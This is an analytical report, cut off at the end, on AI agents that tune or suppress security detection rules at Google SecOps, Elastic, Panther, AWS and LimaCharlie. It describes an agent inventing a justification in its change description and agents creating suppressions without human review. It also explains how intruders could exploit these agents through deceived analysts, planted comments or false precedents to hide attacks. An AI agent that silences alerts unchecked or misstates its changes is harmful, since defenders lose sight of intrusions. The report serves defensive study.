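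The accounts employee would appear on that list with a score of 13. Some of the travelling salespeople would also appear, and someone would have to investigate them again. The team also needs its own record of each severity change, since the revert button shows only the value the rule started with. It is quicker to sort entities by current activity score and investigate those at 11 or 12, but this works only while the signals are less than 14 days old.

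## Agents that turn closed cases into proposed rule changes

Some security teams keep their detection rules as text files in a code repository, often on GitHub, which records who changed each line and when. This practice, called detection-as-code, gives a team the change history that Insight Trainer's revert button lacks, and it gives an AI agent files to edit. The agent can also read the comments in closed cases, so it has more information than just the verdict an analyst picked from a list.

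*Detection-as-Code Rule Tuning Workflow*, a published runbook (written procedure) for an AI model to follow, sets out how such an agent could work. It belongs to a collection that DanDye (2025) introduced in *AI Runbooks for Google SecOps* as a showcase that was not ready for production, crediting Google's Gemini model with much of the content. Four days earlier, another Google employee, David-French (2025), had demonstrated a similar process as a proof of concept in *Tuning Rules in Google Security Operations Using Gemini and MCP Servers*. The runbook is therefore evidence of how people design these agents, but not of how well they perform in a real SOC.

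### From a comment to a deployed rule

The process has six steps:

1. The agent searches for cases that analysts closed in the last seven days as normal behaviour, a false positive or authorised activity, and that contain an analyst's comment.
2. It reads the comments for tuning instructions and extracts the name of the detection rule, the type of change and the specific conditions, such as a user or a hostname.
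3. It finds the rule's file in the repository and edits the query.
4. It opens a pull request, which is a proposed code change that other people can review before it joins the main copy. The request contains the edit, the analyst's comment, a link to the case and the expected effect on false positives.
5. An automated pipeline checks the syntax, tests the rule on sample events and runs it over the last 30 days of logs.
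6. Once the change reaches the main copy, the pipeline repeats the checks, deploys the rule to the SIEM and notifies the team.

A single comment can start this process, whereas Sentinel's recommendation in Microsoft's example drew on two closures and Insight Trainer analyses 60 days of closures. The runbook also outlines a weekly job that picks detection rules with a false-positive rate above 70%, looks for tuning feedback in their cases and opens pull requests.

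The agent's search treats false positives and authorised activity alike. A detection rule that correctly reported an authorised remote-control program can therefore get the same exclusion as a rule with a faulty condition, as in the runbook's main example.

### One comment about ScreenConnect

The example rule raises a medium-severity alert when someone starts ScreenConnect, TeamViewer or AnyDesk. Help desks use these programs every day to control other people's computers over the network, and intruders use them for the same purpose.

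In case 4232, the analyst calls the alert a false positive and writes that the user jack.torrance has permission to run ScreenConnect "in our environment". She then asks for a change that excludes events where the hostname "!=" (is not) desktop-7xl2kp3. Taken literally, this would exclude every machine except that desktop. The agent instead excludes ScreenConnect when Jack runs it on the desktop.

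Her comment and the agent's edit give three possible scopes:

| Scope | Basis | What it would hide | What would still raise an alert |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The user everywhere | Her statement about Jack's permission | ScreenConnect under Jack's account on any machine | ScreenConnect under other accounts; TeamViewer and AnyDesk |
| Every machine but one | Her literal request | All three programs, under any account, on every other machine | All three programs on the desktop |
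| The user on one machine | The agent's combination of the two | ScreenConnect under Jack's account on the desktop | Everything else the rule covers |

If the exclusion covered Jack on every machine, an intruder with his password could start ScreenConnect on a server Jack had never used, and this rule would not fire. Following the request literally would be far worse, because in a company with 2,000 machines it would switch the rule off on 1,999 of them. It would also leave the original problem unsolved if the alert came from the desktop, the one machine where the rule would still work.

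The analyst probably negated a condition twice, a common mistake in query languages. Engineers leave a machine out of a query by adding the condition that the hostname is not that machine, and she may have put "exclude" in front of that condition. If so, she may have wanted to exempt the desktop for all users, which is a fourth scope.

The agent sensibly picked the narrowest of these, but in the example it doesn't point out the contradiction or ask the analyst what she meant. Its description of the change also refers to "legitimate IT operations", which the analyst never mentioned. Jack might work in accounts and have taken a call from someone who offered to fix his printer. A reviewer who reads the description without the analyst's comment would be more reassured than the case justifies.

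Even the narrow exclusion would hide that caller's later sessions if he were an intruder who talked Jack into running a ScreenConnect client that connects to the intruder's own server. The program, account and machine would all match the exclusion. If Jack had told the analyst that the first session was ordinary computer support, she would have closed the case wrongly, and the exclusion would hide every session after it. Adding a condition on the server's address would distinguish the company's own ScreenConnect service from the intruder's, provided the logs contain that address.

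### Why a comment carries more authority than a code

A disposition code describes one alert. In the comment on case 4232, the analyst also makes a claim about Jack's permissions and gives an instruction about how the rule should behave in future. The agent acts on the instruction, but the workflow has no step for checking the claim against a list of approved software or with whoever manages ScreenConnect.

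So anyone who can comment on a case can in effect draft a change to a detection rule. That might include a new analyst or a triage agent whose notes the case system stores as analyst comments. An intruder who deceives an analyst about one alert may also influence how the analyst words the exception. If Jack's caller told him to say that IT would use ScreenConnect "on all your machines from now on", that phrase could end up in the comment and then in the query.

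Free text does help the reviewer, because she can check a stated reason. She can ask the IT department whether Jack uses ScreenConnect, but the code "False Positive" gives her no specific claim to test. Panther, which sells a SIEM with built-in AI agents, likewise warns in *AI Detection Engineering* that closures without reasons are a poorer signal for tuning.

Some services give plain-language instructions formal authority. Straka's *The key of AI* describes how customers of Red Canary, a managed detection company, type exceptions into a dedicated part of its portal. Each instruction is reviewed, the portal records who added or changed it, and Red Canary can override it when it suspects a threat. In the runbook, review starts only after the agent has converted the comment into code. The runbook recommends standard comment templates, which could have prevented the confusion over the hostname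 but can't establish whether Jack had permission.

### Elastic's workflow, in which an analyst asks for the change

Elastic's own security team requires an analyst to request tuning. Jewitt's *Automating detection tuning requests with Kibana cases* describes two fields that the team added to its cases: a switch labelled "Open tuning request?", which is off by default, and a text box for details.

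An automated job searches for recently updated cases with the switch on and collects the alerts attached to them. It then looks on GitHub for an open request about the same detection rule. If one exists, the job adds the case to it. Otherwise, it opens a new request. It also sends a message with links to the case and the request to the detection engineers, who decide what to change.

With this design, an analyst can close an alert as harmless without triggering a rule change, which takes a separate request. An attacker who wants a rule changed therefore needs the analyst to close an alert and also find it annoying enough to request the change. With the request, the job can pass on the name of the person who last updated the case, so the engineer knows whom to ask.

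An analyst can use the switch to request tuning before she finishes the investigation, because the job's search doesn't require a closed case. If she later finds an intruder, someone has to remember to withdraw the request. Combining requests lets an engineer compare, for example, five cases about one rule, but four genuine complaints may also make a false one look credible.

The team uses other fields to record whether the detection rule was valid and whether the alert was a true positive. Separate answers could distinguish a faulty rule from one that correctly found harmless activity. Jewitt reports a dramatic improvement in reducing false positives but gives no figures.

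Elastic's team has begun to experiment with AI agents that add context to requests and might recommend the rule change. *Agentic Frameworks*, Ayenson's paper on building such agents, describes an agent that notices a monitoring script causing many false positives in a rule for failed Windows logins and proposes an exclusion. The agent could then look for trends among existing exclusions and propose similar ones for other rules. Those later proposals would be based on earlier exclusions, so one wrongly closed case could affect detection rules that raised no alert in that case. Ayenson suggests that an engineer might review and approve the changes.

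### Panther's closed-loop tuning

At the end of 2025, Panther told customers to request tuning advice by typing a prompt on the alerts page. The company announced a more automatic version on March 19, 2026. SiliconANGLE's *Panther rolls out AI SOC Platform with agents that learn and improve* (2026) reported that every triage outcome becomes a label that "automatically tunes detection logic over time".

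Panther's product description, *Detection Engine*, is more modest, with only the diagnosis and the drafting of rule changes automated. When an alert turns out to be a false positive, the AI traces it to the detection rule that raised it and considers whether the logic needs refining. If so, it opens a pull request on GitHub with the edited code, a plain-language explanation and unit tests, which are small checks that the code gives the expected answer for chosen events. The customer's engineers review the request, and "Nothing deploys without your approval." Computer Weekly's *Panther AI SOC platform ‘closes loop’ on security Ops* uses the same launch phrase about automatic tuning, then explains that the changes arrive as "reviewable code".

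Panther also closes benign alerts automatically when the AI's confidence reaches a threshold that the customer sets. If the AI wrongly judges an alert to be a false positive, it could then write both a rule change based on that verdict and the tests for that change. The engineer who reviews the pull request might be the first person to look at the alert, and to catch the mistake she would have to investigate it after the system had already closed it.

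Human approval does not always include review by a colleague. Panther's documentation lists an AI tool that creates or updates a detection rule directly in the product, without a pull request, and another that updates the status and quality rating of up to 100 alerts at once. The AI has the same permissions as the person using it. Panther promises human approval for every write, but if the person who typed the prompt is also the approver, nobody else has checked the change.

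Panther reports that its customer Docker reduced false positives by 85% and that another customer, Infoblox, cut its tuning time by 70%. Like Sumo Logic's averages, these figures do not count any attacks the customers missed as a result.

### After the sale to Databricks

Reuters' *Databricks strikes deal to buy Panther Labs in cybersecurity push* (2026) reported on June 16 that the data analytics company Databricks had agreed to buy Panther, and the sale has since gone through. Panther remains fully supported for existing customers. Databricks is building Panther's features into its own SIEM, Lakewatch, and the two products will eventually merge.

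The future of the approval step is less clear. Panther still promises it on its site. *Databricks Completes Acquisition of Panther* describes agents that learn from analysts' feedback and "automate rule optimization". It also mentions version control and automated deployment, but no approval for tuning changes. Databricks also lists modifying existing rules to reduce false positives among the tasks that Genie, Lakewatch's built-in AI, automates. A short announcement can omit a step that the product still has, so this is weak evidence that Databricks has dropped the review. A customer moving to Lakewatch should ask whether an engineer can still reject a rule change before it takes effect.

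### Checks before deployment

The runbook's pipeline starts with a syntax check, which finds problems such as a missing bracket. All three scopes in the ScreenConnect example would pass, because each is valid code.

Tests on sample events can catch an exclusion with the wrong scope. If a test expects an alert when another employee starts AnyDesk on another machine, an exclusion that follows the analyst's literal request would fail it. But an agent that believes Jack's sessions are harmless will write a test that expects no alert when he starts ScreenConnect on his desktop. The exclusion passes that test, which confirms only that the code does what the agent intended.

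A team that copies the published pipeline may not get these checks. The commands for the sample test and the 30-day test identify the rule through a GitHub variable called "changed_files", which contains the number of changed files. After the edit to the ScreenConnect rule, the pipeline would therefore try to test a rule named "1". The pipeline also deploys whatever reaches the main branch. To stop the agent from putting its own change there, the team has to restrict the agent's access or require approvals in GitHub's settings, which the runbook doesn't cover.

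### Why the backtest agrees with a false closure

A backtest runs the edited rule over old logs to see what it would have done. The runbook uses the last 30 days of logs "to estimate impact", which mainly means counting alerts. Panther's *Data Replay (Beta)* describes a similar preview of the alerts a changed rule would have raised. A backtest can expose an edit that is far too broad. If the agent had followed the analyst's literal request, the backtest would have shown alerts disappearing from nearly every machine in the company.

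The runbook also recommends checking changes against past true positives, and for that the team needs the dispositions. Suppose the narrow exclusion would have removed 12 alerts in the last 30 days, all from Jack's desktop, and analysts closed all 12 as false positives. The result depends on which record the team uses:

| Source of the verdicts | False positives removed | True positives lost |
| --- | --- | --- |
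| The analysts' dispositions | 12 | 0 |
| What happened, if three sessions were the intruder's | 9 | 3 |

The backtest can only produce the upper row, because the truth about the three sessions isn't in the case records. It would give the same 12 and 0 if every session had been harmless, so the result is no evidence about whether the closures were right. The test is circular because the agent proposed the exclusion on the basis of a disposition, and the test then counts that disposition in the exclusion's favour.

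A longer test period doesn't solve this if the same explanation persuaded analysts each time. A narrow exclusion makes the problem worse because it only removes alerts about one person on one machine, which are likely to share an explanation. The literal request would have affected thousands of unrelated alerts, possibly including an attack that someone had correctly identified.

A short window may also contain no attacks. If analysts confirm an attack through this rule once every 90 days on average, and the attacks are independent, there is about a 72% chance that a given 30-day window contains none. A finding of "no true positives lost" would then be correct only because the window contained no true positives.

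*Tuning, Coverage & Continuous Improvement*, a guide to AI in detection engineering, calls the resulting mistake "tuning to silence," in which a team lowers the false-positive rate without measuring whether the rule still catches the bad case. Panther also warns that analysts won't see wrongly suppressed true positives in their normal work. It recommends lowering an alert's severity before removing it, and reviewing samples of suppressed alerts on a schedule.

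### Replaying a known attack

The team can get evidence that doesn't depend on an analyst's verdict from recordings of staged attacks, because the people who made them knew which activity was the attack. Contreras's *TOTAL-REPLAY* describes a tool that feeds recorded attack logs into Splunk, another SIEM. Users can select the recordings by detection rule, by whole attack scenario or by technique in ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods.

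Suppose the team replays a recording in which an intruder uses ScreenConnect on a laboratory machine under a laboratory account. If the exclusion covers every machine except Jack's desktop, the edited rule misses the attack and the test correctly fails. If the exclusion covers Jack everywhere, or only Jack on his desktop, the rule still raises an alert because the laboratory account isn't Jack's. The test then passes, even though the exclusion could hide the same attack against Jack.

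To test the exclusion, an engineer has to replace the account and machine in the recording with Jack's account and desktop. The edited rule will then miss the attack, as she could have predicted from the code. It is harder to predict whether another rule will catch it. If she also replays the intruder's next steps and another rule raises an alert, the exclusion may be tolerable. If no rule does, the exclusion leaves a lasting blind spot on that desktop, and she can add the server's address to the condition or reject the change.

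An AI system can also simulate the attack. The agent described in Google Cloud's *Use the Detection Engineering Agent* reads a threat report, creates artificial log events that mimic the threat and checks whether any existing rule matches them. Google designed it to find gaps that need new rules, but a team could run the same check before and after adding an exclusion. The team would still have to put the excluded names into the events.

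Someone still has to investigate the sessions in case 4232, because a replay can show what an exclusion would hide in future but not whether an intruder was behind those sessions.

### What the reviewers have to check

The runbook's two regular reviewers are a detection engineer, who checks the technical implementation, and the head of the SOC, who considers the operational effect. A security architect also approves high-risk changes. The runbook does not explicitly assign any of them to reopen the case.

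Reviewers use their checklist to check whether the exclusion avoids blind spots, fits the false-positive pattern, isn't too broad and preserves the detection of real threats. Every exclusion hides something, so they have to judge whether they can accept what it hides. A narrow exclusion will usually look fine. The checklist also requires an expiry date for temporary exceptions, but Jack's has none, so it would stay in place after he left the company unless someone removed it.

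The runbook warns against excluding entire subnets, but one of its examples excludes a development network with 65,536 addresses. Its sample dashboard counts 12 of 15 weekly changes as "automated" and lists three pending reviews. Perhaps the agent drafted those 12 and people approved them, but a team could read the dashboard as permission to skip the review.

The number of changes matters too, because reopening the cases behind 15 changes a week would take an engineer five hours at 20 minutes per change. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* warns that sending every agent action to a person leads to rubber-stamp approvals, and recommends saving human review for high-risk decisions. The drawback for tuning is that a change suppressing alerts for one user on one machine looks like the lowest-risk change on the list, but may be all that an intruder on that machine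 needs.

A second runbook in the collection, *Detection Rule Validation & Tuning Runbook*, requires more investigation before anyone proposes a change. By default, the agent looks at 90 days of alerts from one detection rule. It opens a sample of the events behind both false and true positives and looks up the users, addresses and files in threat intelligence. It also searches the logs for attacks the rule may have missed, then hands its recommendations to engineers. In Jack's case, these steps might turn up the unfamiliar server. But for alerts that analysts closed as false positives, the agent has to work out why the rule "triggered incorrectly", so it assumes from the start that the closure was right.

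If the reviewers miss the problem, the repository still makes it easier to fix. Suppose an investigator learns months later that an intruder was behind case 4232. She can search the change history for the case number, find the exclusion and see who approved it, which she could not do with Sentinel's edited query. She can then reverse the change.

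## Services and agents that apply suppressions themselves

In the runbook and at Panther, an engineer is supposed to read each proposed change before it takes effect. Two other systems can apply changes without that review. Through its AWS Security Incident Response service, Amazon Web Services (AWS) sorts a customer's alerts and adjusts the customer's suppression rules. LimaCharlie, a security platform aimed largely at firms that monitor many customers, has demonstrated an AI agent that writes suppressions and turns them on in response to one prompt.

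### How AWS turns a false positive into a suppression

The AWS service works on alerts, which AWS calls findings. They come from GuardDuty, AWS's threat detection service, and from outside products that report through Security Hub, where AWS collects findings from different tools. In September 2025, AWS described the process:

1. Software sorts the findings using threat intelligence and information about the customer, such as its known addresses and user identities.
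2. AWS's incident response staff investigate potential threats and decide whether they are true or false positives.
3. The service escalates confirmed threats to the customer.
4. False positives trigger updates to the sorting software and to the suppression rules in GuardDuty and Security Hub.

According to AWS's *Detect and Analyze*, when the service's staff don't know whether a finding is expected behaviour for a customer, they ask by opening a case marked as proactive. As the answers come in, AWS customises the service so that it contacts the customer less often.

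AWS doesn't say how many false positives lead to a suppression rule. Its general advice to GuardDuty customers is to write one only after they have repeatedly identified false positives.

GuardDuty raises a finding when someone uses a server's credentials from outside AWS, which may mean that an intruder has stolen them. The finding also appears if a company routes its cloud traffic through a gateway in its own building. For that case, AWS recommends a suppression rule that covers this type of finding for the gateway's address, which is 198.51.100.6 in its example.

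Suppose an administrator correctly confirms to AWS that that address belongs to the company. An intruder on the office network who steals a server's credentials will use the same gateway, so the rule will hide the theft too. As with Sentinel's port scanner, a true answer about the address doesn't show who was using it.

An intruder who controlled a case handler's account could also answer the question himself. On April 22, 2026, AWS removed the multi-factor login condition from its ready-made permissions for case handlers. Customers can still require a second factor by other means, and they have good reason to, because case handlers can influence suppressions.

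### What a GuardDuty suppression hides

GuardDuty continues to generate findings that match a suppression rule but archives them immediately. AWS's *Suppression rules in GuardDuty* lists four places that do not receive them: Security Hub, the investigation tool Detective, S3 file storage, and EventBridge, which passes events to other software. A separate SIEM that gets its findings through these channels won't receive them either, so an analyst searching it would miss, for example, a suppressed finding about stolen server credentials.

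She can still find the archived finding in GuardDuty for 90 days. If the theft happened on March 1 and the company discovers the intruder in July, the finding will have expired. Customers who export findings to S3 won't have a copy there either. The company may have kept the underlying activity logs, but someone would have to work out again which entries were suspicious.

A suppressed finding also doesn't start a malware scan, and GuardDuty can't use it to recognise an attack with several stages. AWS gives the example of an intruder who breaks into a container (a packaged application), obtains privileged access tokens and then reaches sensitive data. If a rule archives every finding about the cluster where the container runs, GuardDuty can't connect these steps, and the customer loses a serious finding that the rule didn't cover.

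AWS staff may also lose the evidence, because the service receives events from the customer's account through an EventBridge rule, and GuardDuty doesn't send suppressed findings to EventBridge. The service also has permission to read findings directly from GuardDuty, so it could review the archived ones, but AWS doesn't describe doing so.

The customer can do the review herself by listing the archived findings and investigating a sample every month. That leaves ample time before the 90 days run out.

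### Who creates the AWS rule and who can remove it

The service creates suppressions through a role, a set of permissions in the customer's account. AWS's *Setup proactive response and alert triaging workflows* describes the feature that creates this role as optional, but AWS's sign-up instructions describe it as already on. Turning on the feature creates the role in every covered account except the organisation's management account, where the customer must add it manually.

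The June 2025 version of the role's published permissions allowed the service to archive findings and create filters, which are the stored conditions behind suppression rules (AWS, 2024). AWS says in its change log that the update also let the service edit and delete filters, but the published permissions include neither action. If the published permissions are correct, the service could create a mistaken suppression at that time but couldn't use this role to withdraw it.

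AWS expanded the role on March 27, 2026. The service can now modify GuardDuty filters that carry the tag `SecurityIncidentResponseManaged=true`, change GuardDuty's settings, and create rules that act automatically on Security Hub findings. Such a rule can be broad enough to suppress every GuardDuty finding from a test account, as in an example from AWS's guidance for security teams.

The customer consents to tuning in general by enabling the feature. AWS does not describe asking the customer to approve individual suppressions or notifying them when one takes effect. The customer can check GuardDuty's list of suppression rules, where the tag should identify the ones the service manages. Each rule can include a description of up to 512 characters, enough for a case number and a reason, but the description is optional. If it is empty, the customer can open a case to ask AWS's engineers, who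 promise a first reply within 15 minutes.

An administrator can delete a suppression in the console or with a single command, but must do so separately in each Region, AWS's term for a geographical group of data centres. If the company has several linked accounts, the owner of a member account must ask the administrator to delete it. GuardDuty's command for creating filters has no option for an expiry date, so a forgotten suppression stays in force.

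Deleting the suppression may not be enough, because the same false positive may also have changed AWS's sorting software. The finding would then reappear in GuardDuty and the SIEM, but AWS might still treat it as expected behaviour and not open a case. The customer would have to tell AWS that the earlier answer was wrong.

### LimaCharlie's single prompt

LimaCharlie's agent can create suppressions without a closed case. Ballmer (2026) published a demonstration in *Agentic AI Security* on March 5. The agent's instructions were to investigate the three noisiest detection rules in a demonstration tenant (one organisation's separate area of the platform) and, where it had "high confidence they are benign", to create, apply and test a false positive rule, which is LimaCharlie's name for a suppression. The agent ranked the detection rules by number of alerts, investigated the top three, and applied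 and tested a suppression for each.

In Sentinel and Sumo Logic, the software at least starts from verdicts that someone else recorded, but here the agent chooses the alerts, decides they are harmless and acts on that decision. Ballmer doesn't identify the three detection rules or describe the evidence the agent examined, so readers can't tell from the demonstration how often its judgement is right.

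A large number of alerts is also poor evidence that the activity is harmless. Malware that contacts its operator once a minute can produce 1,440 alerts a day, which could easily put the rule that detects it among the top three. The agent would then examine the malware's alerts, but if it mistook the regular connections for a software updater's, it would suppress those alerts.

In *Detection Engineering with LimaCharlie and Claude Code* (2026), Ballmer explains that the "high confidence" condition is intentional and that the agent leaves uncertain cases to people. This should prevent some mistakes, though an agent can still be wrong when it is confident.

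LimaCharlie's *False Positive Rules* (2025) shows how little text a broad suppression needs:

```
op: is
path: routing/hostname
value: web-server-2
```

These three lines hide every detection from web-server-2, whichever rule produced it. Another example hides all detections involving a file called `this_is_fine.exe` in any folder, so an intruder could hide detections of his own program by giving it that name. LimaCharlie lets users set an expiry date, but the prompt in the demonstration didn't include one.

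### A test that only confirms silence

The last step in the demonstration was to confirm that the suppressions worked. Suppose an inventory program on web-server-2 keeps triggering a detection rule for encoded commands, which intruders use to disguise what they are running. The agent could write a suppression of any of three widths:

| What the suppression covers | Inventory program runs again | Intruder runs another encoded command on web-server-2 | Intruder runs one on a laptop |
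| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The program's exact command on that server | No alert | Alert | Alert |
| Everything on that server | No alert | No alert | Alert |
| The whole detection rule | No alert | No alert | No alert |

All three suppressions pass a test that checks only that the inventory program no longer raises an alert. The widest is the most likely to pass, because it would work despite a mistake about the program's name or command.

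To find out whether attacks remain visible, the agent would have to run something that should still raise an alert. Another of LimaCharlie's automated pipelines tests new detection rules by triggering activity on a computer with an extension based on Atomic Red Team, a public collection of small simulated attacks. Running the same simulation on web-server-2 after the suppression would expose the two wider versions.

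Neither test would reveal that the "inventory program" belonged to an intruder, a limit they share with replays of recorded attacks.

### From a demonstration to an hourly job

A week later, Ballmer's *Use Agentic SOC-as-Code to Right-Size Your AI Operations* (2026) described a version that runs continuously, using a set of agents for newly connected organisations that have many alerts and no suppressions. Once an hour, one agent goes through all the detections and "aggressively creates narrow FP rules". When the alerts settle down, the customer can switch to a different set of agents that investigates alerts individually, but the suppressions remain.

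If an intruder is already inside, his activity would be part of the first data the agent processes, and the agent's main task is to reduce noise. If it suppresses the alerts he triggers in the first week, the more careful agents that take over later will never receive them. A team could reduce this risk by setting every suppression from this period to expire soon after the later agents take over, so that they have to assess the activity again.

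Westin, LimaCharlie's own engineer, was more cautious about automatic deployment. He said in *Detection Engineering with LimaCharlie and Claude Code* that he would not let the AI deploy detection rules it had written to production before he had read them, though he was comfortable giving it control of a single disposable tenant. He still saw a use for AI-written suppressions at firms with hundreds of customers, where the same agent could look for noise in every tenant.

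refractionPOINT, the company behind LimaCharlie, also offers a more cautious option called *detection-tuner*, a set of instructions for AI agents. An agent following them looks at seven days of detections and asks the operator to approve each suppression before deployment.

### Why vendors automate the last step

The main argument for both systems is the volume of alerts. AWS's *Security Incident Response* reports that automated triage filters out over 99% of findings. At the service's launch, TechTarget's *AWS launches automated service for incident response* quoted AWS's Rossman as saying, "Noise suppression is key". If a team of two receives 500 alerts a day and has time for 50, it already misses 450, and which ones it misses is partly luck. Removing 400 harmless alerts could help the team catch more attacks.

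The 99% doesn't measure how much the suppression rules hide, because triage can also set a finding aside without archiving it. AWS also doesn't say how many of the filtered findings were real attacks.

LimaCharlie emphasises speed and cost. Ballmer says the agent completes in seconds what would take analysts most of an hour. The hourly job costs about $5 an hour when it finds only false positives, while dismissing a false positive individually costs about 10 cents. At 300 false positives an hour, dismissing them individually would cost $30, so a small firm with a new customer that generates many false positives has a clear reason to process them in bulk.

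The two systems make different compromises:

| | AWS Security Incident Response | LimaCharlie demonstration |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Evidence | Automated triage, staff investigation and sometimes the customer's answer | The agent's own reading of frequent alerts |
| Approval | Consent to the feature | The prompt, before anyone knows what the suppressions will be |
| Expiry | None offered by GuardDuty | Optional |
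| Reversal | Delete the suppression in each Region, and ask AWS to correct its triage | Edit or delete the suppression in the tenant |

AWS has the stronger evidence, because an experienced investigator may have looked at the finding and the customer may have supplied information that no log contains. However, its triage is harder for the customer to inspect. In LimaCharlie, the customer can read the suppression to see exactly what it covers, but may be the first person to question it. A LimaCharlie suppression can also be harder to reverse if a firm uses the platform to push it to many tenants, which takes seconds, because the firm then has to remove it from all of them.

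### Built-in rules that Microsoft wrote itself

In February 2026, Microsoft activated default tuning rules that also change which alerts people see without asking them about each one. These rules don't depend on a customer's closed cases. Microsoft's *New Built-in Alert Tuning Rules optimize your incident and alert queues* (2026) lists 12 rules for informational and low-severity alerts from Defender for Office 365, the company's email protection product. They cover events such as a user reporting an email as phishing, or Defender removing a message with a malicious link after delivery.

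Microsoft chose the alert types on the suppression list, so intruders can't add one by getting an analyst to close a case wrongly. But they can read the list, which is the same for every customer that keeps the default. Microsoft partly compensates by running an automated investigation for selected alerts and reopening those that need an analyst.

Customers could inspect these rules from January 25 and switch them off before they became active on February 5. Customers can still disable them at any time. The preview let administrators see a rule before it hid anything, an option AWS doesn't describe for its derived suppressions.

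### Alerts about the suppressions themselves

A SIEM that doesn't receive suppressed findings can still detect that someone created the suppression. CloudTrail, AWS's record of actions in an account, logs changes to GuardDuty separately from the findings. Elastic's *AWS GuardDuty Detection Suppression*, a public detection rule created in July 2026, checks those logs every five minutes and raises a high-severity alert for three kinds of change:

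- Someone activates a list of trusted addresses, whose traffic GuardDuty will then ignore.
- Someone activates a changed list of known threats.
- Someone disables GuardDuty without deleting it.

Despite its name, Elastic's rule doesn't detect the creation of a GuardDuty suppression rule. According to AWS's *Creating suppression rules in GuardDuty*, the CreateFilter action creates these rules when set to ARCHIVE, but Elastic's query contains neither CreateFilter nor UpdateFilter. An intruder with the right permissions, or AWS's own service, could therefore suppress a finding type without triggering Elastic's rule.

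A team could fill the gap with a second detection rule along these lines:

```
event.provider: "guardduty.amazonaws.com"
and event.outcome: "success"
and event.action: ("CreateFilter" or "UpdateFilter")
```

This would also report ordinary saved searches, which use the same action, so the team should check each result for the ARCHIVE setting. If the team uses AWS Security Incident Response, many of the remaining alerts may come from that service's role. If an engineer excluded the role as a known, legitimate source, she would be alerted only to suppressions that people create. She could instead give the role's changes a lower severity and have someone review them weekly, along with the findings those changes have archived.

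## Past closures used as precedent by triage agents

Some triage agents get much the same effect as a suppression without creating one that a SIEM can report. When a new alert arrives, they look up how analysts closed similar cases and take those verdicts into account, so a past closure serves as a precedent. The detection rule still raises the alert, but the agent describes the activity as familiar and harmless, and the analyst closes the case in seconds. If the earlier closure was wrong, it works as an unwritten suppression, because analysts keep dismissing the attack when it reappears in the queue.

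### Elastic's three agents

The Elastic team that built the tuning-request switch also runs a triage pipeline of this kind in its own SOC. Before any agent starts, Elastic's software collects background on the alert. It fetches the investigation guide, a set of instructions that detection engineers write for each rule. It checks the personnel system for users who have just joined, are about to leave or work in a high-risk department. It also looks up the cases that analysts closed for the same detection rule in the last 30 days. Three agents then run in turn:

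1. The Pattern Finder compares the new alert with the past cases. Its prompt says that the analyst's closure reason and written explanation "should be seen as the truth". It reports what share of recent cases were harmless and whether the activity is rare or common, and it links to any case with exactly the same type of activity.
2. The L1 Investigation Agent runs its own queries and reaches a verdict. Its report must state whether the current alert matches or contradicts the pattern.
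3. The Summarizer combines both results into a comment on the case and a Slack message. Its prompt asks for an opening of one or two sentences, written for an analyst with five seconds to spare, with "no hedging".

The Slack message has a button labelled "Close Case: AI Correct". One click assigns the case to the analyst, fills in the closure notes, tags the case and closes it. She can do this from her phone.

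Past closures give triage agents context that an experienced analyst would already have. In Elastic's example, a rule has fired 50 times and 48 of the alerts were false positives, which is a good reason to doubt the 51st. Agents can also use the history to correct the AI's ratings. In one real case, the Pattern Finder found that the AI had previously rated similar alerts too high, and it cited tuning requests that analysts had already filed.

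### How a one-click closure becomes evidence

Suppose a detection rule flags tunnels, programs that open a path from the internet to an internal computer. Developers use them to show unfinished websites to colleagues, but intruders also use them to regain access. On 2 March the rule raises an alert about a developer's laptop. An analyst messages the developer, but an intruder who controls his account poses as him and replies that he is testing a website. The analyst closes the case as a benign positive and records the explanation.

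The intruder opens another tunnel on 20 March. The Pattern Finder links to the case of 2 March, and the investigating agent finds nothing that contradicts it. The summary lists the tunnel as benign, and an analyst clicks the button. The same thing happens on 10 April.

| Alert | Earlier cases about this laptop in the lookup | How the case closes | In the lookup until |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 March | None | The analyst believes the reply | 1 April |
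| 20 March | 2 March | One click | 19 April |
| 10 April | 20 March | One click | 10 May |

By 10 April, the only case in which anyone asked the developer has dropped out of the lookup. The agents now rely on the 20 March closure, which an analyst made because the agents had relied on the 2 March closure. The 30-day window breaks this chain only if a month passes without another tunnel.

Elastic tags cases closed with the button, so its engineers could presumably leave them out of the history, but the published prompt doesn't distinguish them from other cases. Elastic also doesn't specify whether the button's automatic notes go into the field for the analyst's explanation. If they do, the Pattern Finder will treat text written by software as an analyst's account of what happened. Either way, it reads old AI summaries in the case comments.

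Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, call a similar loop "error reproduction". An agent draws a wrong lesson from its past work, acts on it, and draws the same lesson again from the results. They got better results from agents that stored only what happened in earlier tasks and how each turned out, and worked out new guidance when they needed it. The Pattern Finder also works out a new pattern for each alert. But in a SOC, the closure is the record of how a case turned out, so this design gives less protection when the closure is wrong.

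The scope of a precedent is also hard to know, because it depends on what the model treats as similar, which might include a colleague's laptop or a production server. An exclusion for the developer's laptop would cover only that laptop, and anyone could read the condition.

On the other hand, each new tunnel raises an alert and gives someone another chance to catch the intruder. Repairs are also easier in one respect, because there is no exclusion to find and delete. If an investigator discovers the intrusion on 15 April, she can reclassify the cases of 20 March and 10 April, and the next lookup should return the corrected verdicts. But correcting only the original case of 2 March changes nothing, because the agents no longer read it.

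### What can stop a false precedent

The investigation guides are probably the best protection in Elastic's design, because the investigating agent must follow them ahead of its general instructions. A guide for the tunnel rule could require the analyst to phone the developer about every new tunnel, however many earlier ones were harmless. That call would have exposed the intruder on 2 March. When a rule has no guide, the agent follows only the general instructions.

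The Pattern Finder has no tools, so it can't close a case or change a rule. According to Elastic, this also ensures that injected content can't override its behaviour, but that seems too strong. The agent still reads comments from old cases, which may repeat file names or commands that an intruder chose, so a planted sentence could distort the pattern the agent passes to the next one. The Pattern Finder can't recommend a low severity, though, because its only options are medium, high and critical.

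The investigating agent can contradict the history only if it retrieves records that show something new, such as a large night-time transfer through the tunnel. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) compared five existing approaches to AI triage on 1,247 alerts. Depending on the approach, between 97 and 208 of the 225 attack investigations included at least one query that returned nothing. Agents that decided without retrieving any records often dismissed attacks. A redesigned agent, AIDA, had an empty result in only ten of the attack investigations, and it escalated 23 of the 26 attacks that all five other approaches had missed. If the queries in Elastic's pipeline return nothing, the past closures may be the agent's only evidence.

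### What the rise from 60% to 92% measures

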